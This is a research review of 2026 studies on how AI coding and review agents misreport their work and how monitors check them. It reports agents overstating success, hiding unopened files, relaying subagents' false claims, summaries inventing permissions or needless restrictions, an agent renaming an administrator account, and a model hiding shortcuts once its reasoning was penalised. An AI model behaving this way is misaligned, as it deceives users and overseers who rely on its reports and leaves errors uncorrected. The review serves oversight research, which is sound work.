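$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{report}, \text{plan}) - \text{LCS}(\text{report}, \text{log})}{\text{length of report}}$$

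LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which may skip entries but must keep their order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it. If it reports an edit and a test run, both steps match the plan but only the edit matches the log, so the index is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

Overall, reports didn't resemble the plan more than the log. The index of how much closer a report was to the plan than to the log had a median of zero and was positive in 39% of sessions. But the index rose with the distance between plan and execution (correlation 0.55), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

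Some of that correlation is built into the index. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The index then can't be above zero, whatever the agent reports. The further execution departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three sequences didn't explain the result, but this limit still applies. Comparing each report with plans from unrelated sessions would show how much drift remains after accounting for this effect. For now, plan drift plausibly explains some false reports, but it hasn't been measured well.

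### Claims the trace doesn't support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims by having a language model judge whether the log supported each one, but the model's verdicts proved unreliable. When a person judged 99 of the same claims without seeing those verdicts, the two agreed on only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted far too many claims, 67% compared with the person's 36%. The researchers therefore concluded only that the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims is probably too low.

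In one case, an agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command that would have created one.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by hand, sampled from SWE-chat, the same public collection of real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. One researcher compared each report with the record, and a second checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if the agent asserted more than the record could establish. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

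By this standard, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of them contained three or more. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector imply that roughly one in five of the claims they could settle was unfaithful. Claims they couldn't settle didn't count against a report, so the true share of affected reports may be higher. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to record them, and most used Claude Code, so the figure may not apply to company code or other agents.

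To see what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent wrote "All clean" when the output showed only that a check had run |
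| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims fall under two headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares also depend on what users notice. Users will easily notice that a program still crashes, but they may not question a wrong explanation of the crash for months. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones counted here.

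Few of these agents made up their work entirely. The 225 tests did pass. In another case, an agent reported a live service as "deployed and healthy", and it was healthy but still running the old version. A reviewer who checks that the tests passed or that the service responds will confirm only the part of the report that was true.

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they leave out most of the user's own reading and testing. But they also include repairs that would have been needed even if the agent had reported its work accurately. The developer with the missing tables, for example, would have needed working code either way.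 The false claim itself led to a restart and a period in which the developer believed the problem was solved, which could do much more harm if someone had put the code into use in the meantime.

### Files the agent never opened

The sessions above show how often agents misreport ordinary work, but each involved a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same five jobs, 20 times each. The jobs included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. Each commercial model could take in all the material for any one job at once. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, then used the tool results to work out which files each agent had opened. They generously counted a file as opened if the agent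 had seen a single line unique to it.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. (The total would have been 1,200, but one model refused three of the jobs.) In 409 of those 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 213 it didn't mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. In the other 152, the agent said it hadn't finished. Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

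Counting only false statements would have made some models look honest. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in eight of its 100 runs, fewer than any other model, but in 54 it didn't mention that its review was incomplete.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as code that stored full payment card numbers. How often defects were missed varied with what the agent had done and written.

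| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file. The misses came mainly from not reading, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the evidence and 2% when they hadn't. The false claims did not cause the misses, but did hide them from readers. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where defects were hardest to find, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

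The first row also shows that an agent could open every file and still miss a third of the defects. Of the agents that opened every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. A true statement that the agent looked at every file is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. A reader would also find it hard to tell that the statement was true. Even if all 366 agents that opened every file had claimed a complete review, such claims would have been correct in only 366 of 775 cases (47%).

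These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the share of everyday tasks left incomplete is probably lower than two-thirds. Yang and colleagues' 37% is a better guide to everyday work. Some newer models may also report their work more accurately. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

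Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If a grader can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, both earn the same reward, and the report takes less effort. The researchers didn't test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI reported reducing those claims by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs.

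### From subagent to orchestrator to user

Smyth and colleagues tested whether sharing the files among several agents would leave fewer unread, using six of the models in another 1,200 runs. The instructions required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and forbade delegation in the other half. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

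| Outcome | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted a gap | 66 | 12 |
| Didn't mention a gap | 69 | 85 |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

With delegation, the agents found 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, and agents almost stopped admitting that their reviews were incomplete. The absence of a warning was therefore even weaker evidence that a review was complete. Delegation didn't necessarily make any given agent less candid, since the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the hardest ones.

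One possible reason is that an orchestrator doesn't see its subagents' work. It gets a short message from each, and if a subagent writes that it reviewed its 40 files when it opened 25, the orchestrator can pass on the false claim with nothing in its context to contradict it. The researchers pooled the files that all the agents had opened, so the counts don't show whether the error started with the subagents or the orchestrator. However, Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

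An orchestrator may also trust its subagents too readily. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), two Claude models rejected a fabrication in a message from a fellow agent but accepted the same fabrication in a subagent's results.

The more subagents there are, the more likely at least one will send back something false. If ten subagents wrote reports as unreliable as those in Yang and colleagues' sample, and their errors were independent, the orchestrator would receive at least one unfaithful claim 99% of the time. It may then plan the next stage around that claim. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to attach evidence to their messages, argues that once one agent accepts a false claim, every agent after it takes the claim as a premise. A digital signature doesn't help, because it proves who sent the message, not whether it is true.

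*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) looked at a working system in which agents announce their fixes to one another. For four of ten announced fixes, the researchers couldn't find the named code where the agent said it was. In two of the four, the agent had named the wrong file, so the fix may have existed somewhere else. Ten announcements are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a false announcement could be dangerous because an agent that reads about a new safeguard may drop its own precautions.

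The account also gets shorter at each step. Ten subagents with 59 actions each might send the orchestrator 40 claims about 590 actions, and the orchestrator might send the user four. A sentence such as "the security review found no serious problems" can reach the user unchanged but without the details needed to check it, such as which files and which version were reviewed. Nobody has measured how often a subagent's false claim reaches the user this way, and Yang and colleagues leave that for future work.

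*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which a separate check decides whether the translated code meets the objective, whatever the worker agent reports. The worker still announces that it is done, blocked or needs more time, and the system uses these announcements to give it feedback. If the worker claims the objective is impossible, the system refers the claim to the user. Such a check works well for translation, where software can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. It is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a sprint plan or a literature review.

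### Permissions that nobody gave

Agents also write reports for themselves. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the agent summarises its progress, the software drops most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and often no person reads the summary. Chu (2026) examined whether these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nobody had given, in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*

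Chu used small open models on made-up office and coding tasks, with a ledger recording which actions were allowed. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. Starting from that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent didn't rename the folder in any of four runs.

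Such errors were rare on fresh tasks. One model added false permissions to 0.1% of its summaries and invented restrictions in 1.2%. The other added false permissions to 1.3% and invented restrictions in 2.4%. These are minimum figures, because the readers (two copies of a Claude model) saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged. At 1.3% per summary, an agent that compacts its history 20 times during a long task would have a 23% chance of writing at least one false permission, if the errors were independent.

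Across two sets of reruns, agents that inherited a sentence falsely saying they had permission took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. Agents did so in 7 of 120 runs when that sentence was replaced, and in none when they had their full history. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

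Invented restrictions do a different kind of harm by leading the agent to ask for approvals that nobody requires. This adds to the needless prompts that people already approve without scrutiny. Removing the false restriction from the summary didn't clearly help. In the main planned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the restriction removed. Most of these restrictions had followed a rejected request, such as an attempt to publish to a place that didn't exist, and the agent still didn't have the right location. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, requests fell to 43.

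Many restrictions in Chu's first set of tasks seem to have begun as guesses. The agent had wondered in its reasoning whether an action might need approval, and the summary stated this possibility as a rule. A vague sentence in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," encouraged this. Chu replaced it with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. On new tasks, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. The fix works only if someone has written down every requirement, as Chu had.

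Larger commercial models may make these mistakes less often, but they still make them. Chu cites an OpenAI notice that some summaries from the training of two of its models contained instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's, and said that better grading had since lowered the rate.

### Which omissions would change a decision?

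Agents' reports aren't meant to be complete, and most of what they omit doesn't matter to a reviewer. A developer deciding whether to accept a change doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened, and a report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 9.4% figure doesn't contradict this, because their measure treats failing to mention a file search the same as failing to mention a deleted database. They identified the irreversible commands in the sessions but don't say how many of those appeared in the agents' reports, which would have been a much better test of whether the reports leave out what matters.

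An omission matters if the reader would have decided differently with the missing fact. Unopened files clearly qualify, since someone about to sign off 240 proofs would want to know that the agent had skipped 60. The agents in that experiment had instructions to describe the scope of their review, so brevity alone doesn't explain the 213 that didn't mention a gap. Omitting the withdrawn approval also qualifies, and it is the clearest case of an omission that changed what happened next, although it misled another run of the same model rather than a person.

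In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, one agent delivered a new version without mentioning that its own records showed the new version doing worse on four tasks. A user choosing between the two versions would need to know that more than anything in the report.

Not every false claim matters, either. One unfaithful report in Yang and colleagues' sample gave a wrong count but still compared two folders correctly. Yang's team didn't grade the claims by seriousness, so 37% is the share of reports containing a false claim, not the share that would lead a reader to the wrong decision. To measure that, researchers would have to give some reviewers the agent's report and others a corrected one, then compare what they accept, which none of these studies did.

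An agent's admissions of failure still seem much safer to believe than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that the record contradicted had claimed success, while none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion turned out to be wrong. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as 13%. A reviewer short of time can act on admitted failures straight away and spend their time checking claims of success.

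Yang and colleagues propose that agents attach to each such claim the version it concerns, the test conditions and what remains unchecked. One agent tested a plug-in for 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real software, then assured the user that it would start normally. The user's next attempt hung. An honest report, no longer than the original, would have given the test result and said that startup in the real software still needed checking.

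Asking agents about the scope of their reviews isn't enough. When Smyth and colleagues did this, most agents whose reviews had gaps still didn't disclose them. But the researchers were able to list every unopened file from the tool results alone. Software that runs agents could print the same list beside the report, so that a reader could see at a glance that "I reviewed every file" was false.

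## Can another model show the reviewer where to look?

Ordinary software can list the files an agent never opened, but it can't easily tell whether a fix solves the user's problem. Another language model might be able to, because it can read a whole trace in minutes and compare it with what the user asked for. Researchers call a model in this role a monitor. A monitor could summarize the trace for the reviewer, check the agent's report against the trace, or flag decisions that the user should have made.

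### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books in layers. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could supervise the model without reading the book, because they could compare each summary with the text one layer below. The results were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

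For an average Interlock trace of 63,000 words, a monitor might summarize each of 21 passages in 150 words, then combine the summaries into one page. A reviewer would start with the page, open the passage summaries behind any sentence that looked odd, then check the original messages and tool results. Reading all 21 passage summaries would take about 13 minutes.

Agent software already summarises in layers whenever subagents report through an orchestrator or an agent compacts its history more than once. Each layer can drop something important. If every layer keeps a crucial event with probability *p*, and the losses are independent, the event survives *k* layers with probability

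$$P(\text{survives}) = p^k$$

If each layer keeps the event with probability *p* = 0.9, all three keep it with probability 0.73. For the overall probability to be 0.9, each layer would need to keep it about 96.5% of the time. After 20 rounds of compaction at 0.9, an event from the start of the task would have a 12% chance of remaining.

Real losses probably aren't independent. Suppose nine in ten crucial events look alarming enough that every layer keeps them, while the tenth looks so ordinary that the bottom layer always drops it. Three layers then keep 90% of the events, but running the same summariser again won't recover the rest. The incident in which the agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" is a likely example of a dropped event. The instruction to ask Alex Turner, the renaming and the misdirected message could fall in different passages, and a model summarising one passage at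 a time might not flag any of them as odd.

### Checking each claim against the log

A monitor can avoid some of this loss by starting from a specific claim and searching the full record for evidence about it. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in an agent's report and compares each with the trace. The researchers based these checks on the types of false claim they had found in earlier reports. For example, it looks at whether a test result belongs to the right version and whether a passing check proves as much as the agent wrote. It then marks claims as faithful or unfaithful and gives the reviewer excerpts and a reason.

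The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports that people had already annotated. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and traces and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Same model, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 484 unfaithful claims | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
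| Wrongly flagged, of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93% | 80% |

Macro-F1 stops the many faithful claims from hiding failures on the unfaithful ones. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flags that are right, with recall (*R*), which is the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers calculated F1 once for unfaithful claims (88.9%) and once for faithful ones (97.2%), then averaged the two to get macro-F1. A monitor that labeled every claim faithful would be correct on 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

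For a reviewer, the number of flags matters more. FaithDetector raised 463 flags, just over one per report, so the reviewer could check about one claim per report instead of nearly six. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to click a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain question didn't. FaithDetector also flagged a true claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

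FaithDetector checks only what a report claims, so it can't be relied on to find omissions. If an agent skips 60 of 240 proofs and doesn't mention it, there is no claim to check. The score also excludes claims that the annotators couldn't settle, and the annotators may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers make better decisions with the detector's output.

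### Finding decisions the user should have made

An agent can make an important decision without making a false claim. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset can change which people a study describes, even if the agent reports this accurately or has no reason to think it matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench to test whether monitors can find such decisions and point to the evidence. It has three tests of 100 examples each.

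In SpecGAP, the researchers delete a few requirements from a project's specification but leave the code that implements them. The monitor must find the behaviours the specification no longer covers, such as how the code scores unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking. In SilentSwap, the researchers leave the specification intact but change five behaviours in the code in ways the project's own tests don't catch. For instance, the code might accept an answer with a similar meaning when the specification requires an exact match.

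FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor is given only the session up to that point and has to identify the decision. In one example, the agent's cleanup risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also developed an "evidence graph" to make a trace easier for a monitor to follow. Ordinary software builds the graph without a language model, so it contains no invented summaries. The software gives an identifier to each paragraph the agent wrote and to each tool call with its result. It groups these pieces into behaviours, which connect a user's request with the agent's actions and reply, and then groups the behaviours by task. The monitor reads the graph and cites the identifiers for any decision it raises, so a reviewer can go straight to the original text.

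The table shows average scores across eight models, on scales from 0 to 1 that differ between tests.

| Test | What the score measures | Without graph | With graph | Best model with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

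FeedbackTrace is the most relevant test for a reviewer, because real users' objections determined the right answers. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors that used the graph. They failed to fully identify 55 to 66 of the 100 decisions, depending on the monitor and which of two models scored the answers. Some of those answers were partly right, and the published scores imply that the monitors missed 31 to 45 decisions completely.

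In each of these failures, the monitor had the relevant evidence but didn't identify which decision to raise with the user, so better searching wouldn't have helped.

The same three monitors did worse on long sessions. Without the graph, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. The median session in that third had about 86,000 tokens, close to the average Interlock trace. All eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so models using more reasoning would probably do better.

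False alarms varied even more than detection. Sun and colleagues gave the three monitors 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that contained such a decision, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, about 27% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, compared with 11% of Luna's and 10% of flags assigned at random.

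The researchers also added the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions to review its own work at certain points. They ran each of five research tasks once with these reviews and once without. In one task, a new configuration classified 90 of 120 cases correctly, compared with 86 for the baseline. Without the reviews, Codex presented this as an improvement. With them, it found that eight of the 80 extra training examples came from the validation data, reported this to the user and kept the baseline.

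In another task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the reviews, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%, and explained its assumption only afterwards. When it had the reviews, it asked the user before choosing. A person can answer such a question in seconds, although the user here preferred accuracy, as Codex had assumed. All five tasks were based on documented failures, and the researchers ran each version only once, so the results don't show how often the reviews would help in ordinary work.

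### Longer accounts make some judges harsher

An agent's account of its own work can influence the monitor that checks it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five models judge restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks gave the user's requirements, several restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed only one, and when it failed, a review showing the failure was always visible.

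The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its answer, from no account to eight steps describing careful verification. They call this a trace, but it came from a template and recorded no real work, so it was closer to a self-report.

The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the account was. But when the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, the judges also rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one. They could still tell correct recommendations from wrong ones about as well (sensitivity, d′, went from 2.4 to 2.7), but they needed less evidence to object (the criterion, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.58). People who review a long run of mostly good work tend to come to need more evidence.

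Part of the problem was that the reviews weren't labelled with their restaurants, which judges gave as their reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Adding labels eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Even with labels, three of the models rejected more correct answers as the accounts became more detailed. Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b went from rejecting 25% of correct answers to rejecting 65%. Judges sometimes treated a requirement as failed just because no review confirmed it. The rejection rates of two Claude Opus models changed much less, so the choice of monitor matters.

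Confidence ratings wouldn't have helped a reviewer spot the mistakes of the worst judge, qwen3-next-80b. Across all conditions, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct answer and 94.9 when it accepted one.

These false alarms create more work for the reviewer. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and the monitor catches all of them. If it also rejects 39% of the correct ones, about 12% of its objections are justified. If it rejects 60% of the correct ones, that share falls to about 8%. A reviewer who finds that eleven of every twelve objections are groundless may start dismissing them automatically, as people do with permission prompts.

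Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the agent's account before a susceptible monitor judges the work. This seems sensible when the monitor can inspect the evidence itself, but FaithDetector needs the account because it checks the account. The experiment also covered only restaurant choices with the decisive evidence in plain view. A persuasive account might still distract a monitor from an error buried in a long trace.

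### What the trace never contained

If an honest run and a run with a hidden shortcut leave identical traces, no monitor that sees only the trace can tell them apart. In information theory this follows from the data-processing inequality. Let *E* be what happened, *T* the trace and *S* a summary based only on the trace. Then

$$I(E;S) \le I(E;T)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can make information easier to find, but it can't add any about the run.

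Yang and colleagues ran into this limit. They collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

Training can also remove information from a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (satisfying the grader without doing the task properly) to the model's reasoning.

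*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

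If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 it took at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that summarised only the reasoning could have reported an improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

The solutions still contained evidence of the shortcuts, so a monitor that also read the code might have caught some of them. But they would be harder to catch without the reasoning. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Google gives the accidental penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

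### Will reviewers defer to the monitor?

A reviewer who accepts an agent's report too readily may also accept a monitor's findings too readily, which would only shift the automation bias from one model to another. The usual solution is to link each finding to its evidence, so the reviewer can check it without searching the whole trace.

The links are most useful for dismissing false alarms. A reviewer who follows FaithDetector's flag on the installation command can quickly see that the command succeeded. But errors that a monitor missed have no flag to follow. Of the 1,893 claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, 63 were unfaithful, so a reviewer checking those claims at random would read about 30 for each error found. In the web-agent experiment, links to screenshots also saved people time but didn't help them catch more errors. Reviewers in the small DiscoveryAgent trial, however, did better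 when they could question an AI auditor.

A reviewer who looks only at what a monitor flags does worse than one with no monitor if the monitor catches fewer errors than the reviewer would alone. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of the errors, and the monitor catches 87%, as FaithDetector did with unfaithful claims. If the reviewer accepts the monitor's correct flags and checks everything else as carefully as before, together they catch 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5, or 93.5%, assuming that their misses are independent. A reviewer who looks only at the flags still catches 87%. If the monitor catches only 40%, a reviewer who also checks everything else catches 70%, but one who looks only at the flags catches 40%, less than the 50% caught with no monitor.

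The monitors in FeedbackTrace were closer to the weaker case, fully identifying 34 to 45 of the 100 decisions. Users had noticed all 100, because the researchers chose the sessions by looking for users' objections. The test doesn't measure how well monitors find decisions that users overlook, which is where users would need them most. For now, it looks much safer to defer to a monitor on whether a report matches the log than on what the user would have wanted.

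## Where do errors enter a workflow, and when can they still be undone?

Finding a mistake helps only if someone can still correct it, and that chance can pass early. In a run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent with administrator access to the company chat renamed its own account "Alex Turner" on the user administration page instead of looking up the real Alex in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake, but it kept reporting that it was still waiting.

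Renaming the administrator's account and sending the message were the only two of the agent's 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent. Both came before the long wait, which was the first obvious sign of trouble. If an operator had noticed the wait and restarted the agent from a saved copy of its memory, the account would still have had the wrong name, and the restarted agent might have found that account when it searched for the real Alex.

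### How early do errors enter?

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 other failed runs, from six systems in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, that mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

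In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received that evidence, but none acted on it. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

So a reviewer would often have had the evidence without investigating further. But contrary evidence is easier to recognise in a run known to have failed. The sample also leaves out every run in which an agent noticed such evidence and recovered.

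A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and no human repeated the work. The researchers also left out the longest traces. They compared Claude's choices in the 88 runs with existing human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier choice may still be consistent with the label, because a wrong assumption in a plan can come before the step that acts on it. However, Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 66% of runs from the system with short runs and only 45% from the one with long runs.

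Most of the 88 runs were short. Fifty-nine came from a system whose median run was nine steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step. Three other studies cover longer work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 coding runs on terminal tasks, of which 1,184 failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) marked first mistakes in 2,518 runs, including many attempts to fix software. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,140 failures to their source, 60% of them in travel planning.

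| Work | Median length of a failed run | Median position of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for teams of agents | 9 or 33 steps, depending on the system | 18% of the way through |
| Terminal tasks | 27 steps | Step 7 (about 26%) |
| Software fixes | 23 steps | Step 14 (about 61%) |
| Mostly travel planning | 145 steps | 48 steps before the end (about 67%) |

The last three percentages are rough because they compare separate medians, but errors clearly don't always enter early. The percentages differ partly because Rahman and colleagues don't count passive reading as a mistake, so the steps a software agent spends looking through code can't contain one. A reviewer who checked only the first fifth of a run would catch many bad plans, but would probably miss most of the errors in software fixes and travel planning.

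### Between the mistake and the first sign

In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16).

In one run, an agent tried to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came 21 steps after the mistake, when a Git command failed because the folder wasn't a repository.

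The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, and in 39% of failed runs there was no gap. A human reviewer could hardly intervene that quickly. But the point of no recovery reflects what these agents did, and a person might still have been able to fix the work later. The researchers put that point at step 6 for the website, yet a person who looked at step 22 could probably have moved the finished pages into the right folder.

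Waiting still has a downside, because mistakes tend to come in runs. Rahman and colleagues found that in software fixes, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Difficult tasks would produce some of this clustering anyway, but we would also expect it if agents build on their mistakes.

It would also be wasteful for a reviewer to step in at every error. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. An agent ignoring an error signal therefore seems a better reason to interrupt than the error itself.

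The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether they had already passed the point of no recovery. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible. Giving it the task's main requirements, instead of only the task's name, raised the share of unrecoverable runs it recognised from 18% to 29%. A person checking unfinished work probably needs the requirements too.

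### Can anyone find the responsible step?

People often disagree about where a failed run went wrong, even when they have the whole record. The annotators for LongRCA Bench were master's and doctoral students in computer science, who could use a model's factual summaries to navigate the record. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time.

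Models do worse at locating mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best found the exact step in 24% of runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models. The best found the first mistake in 27% of failed software fixes and 32% of failed terminal tasks, and got within three steps about half the time. Newer models may be better. A much smaller model that Rahman's team trained on labelled runs located mistakes more accurately than the large models they compared it with.

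People agreed far more in the other two studies. Cohen's kappa for the location of the first mistake was 0.73 in Rahman and colleagues' study, and Zhao and colleagues report values from 0.78 to 0.94 for their main labels. Both studies used shorter runs, which should make agreement easier. Zhao's annotators also started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, and some of Rahman's saw suggestions from a model. Two people who start with the same suggestion may agree because of it, so the 40% is probably a better guide to what unaided reviewers would do with long runs.

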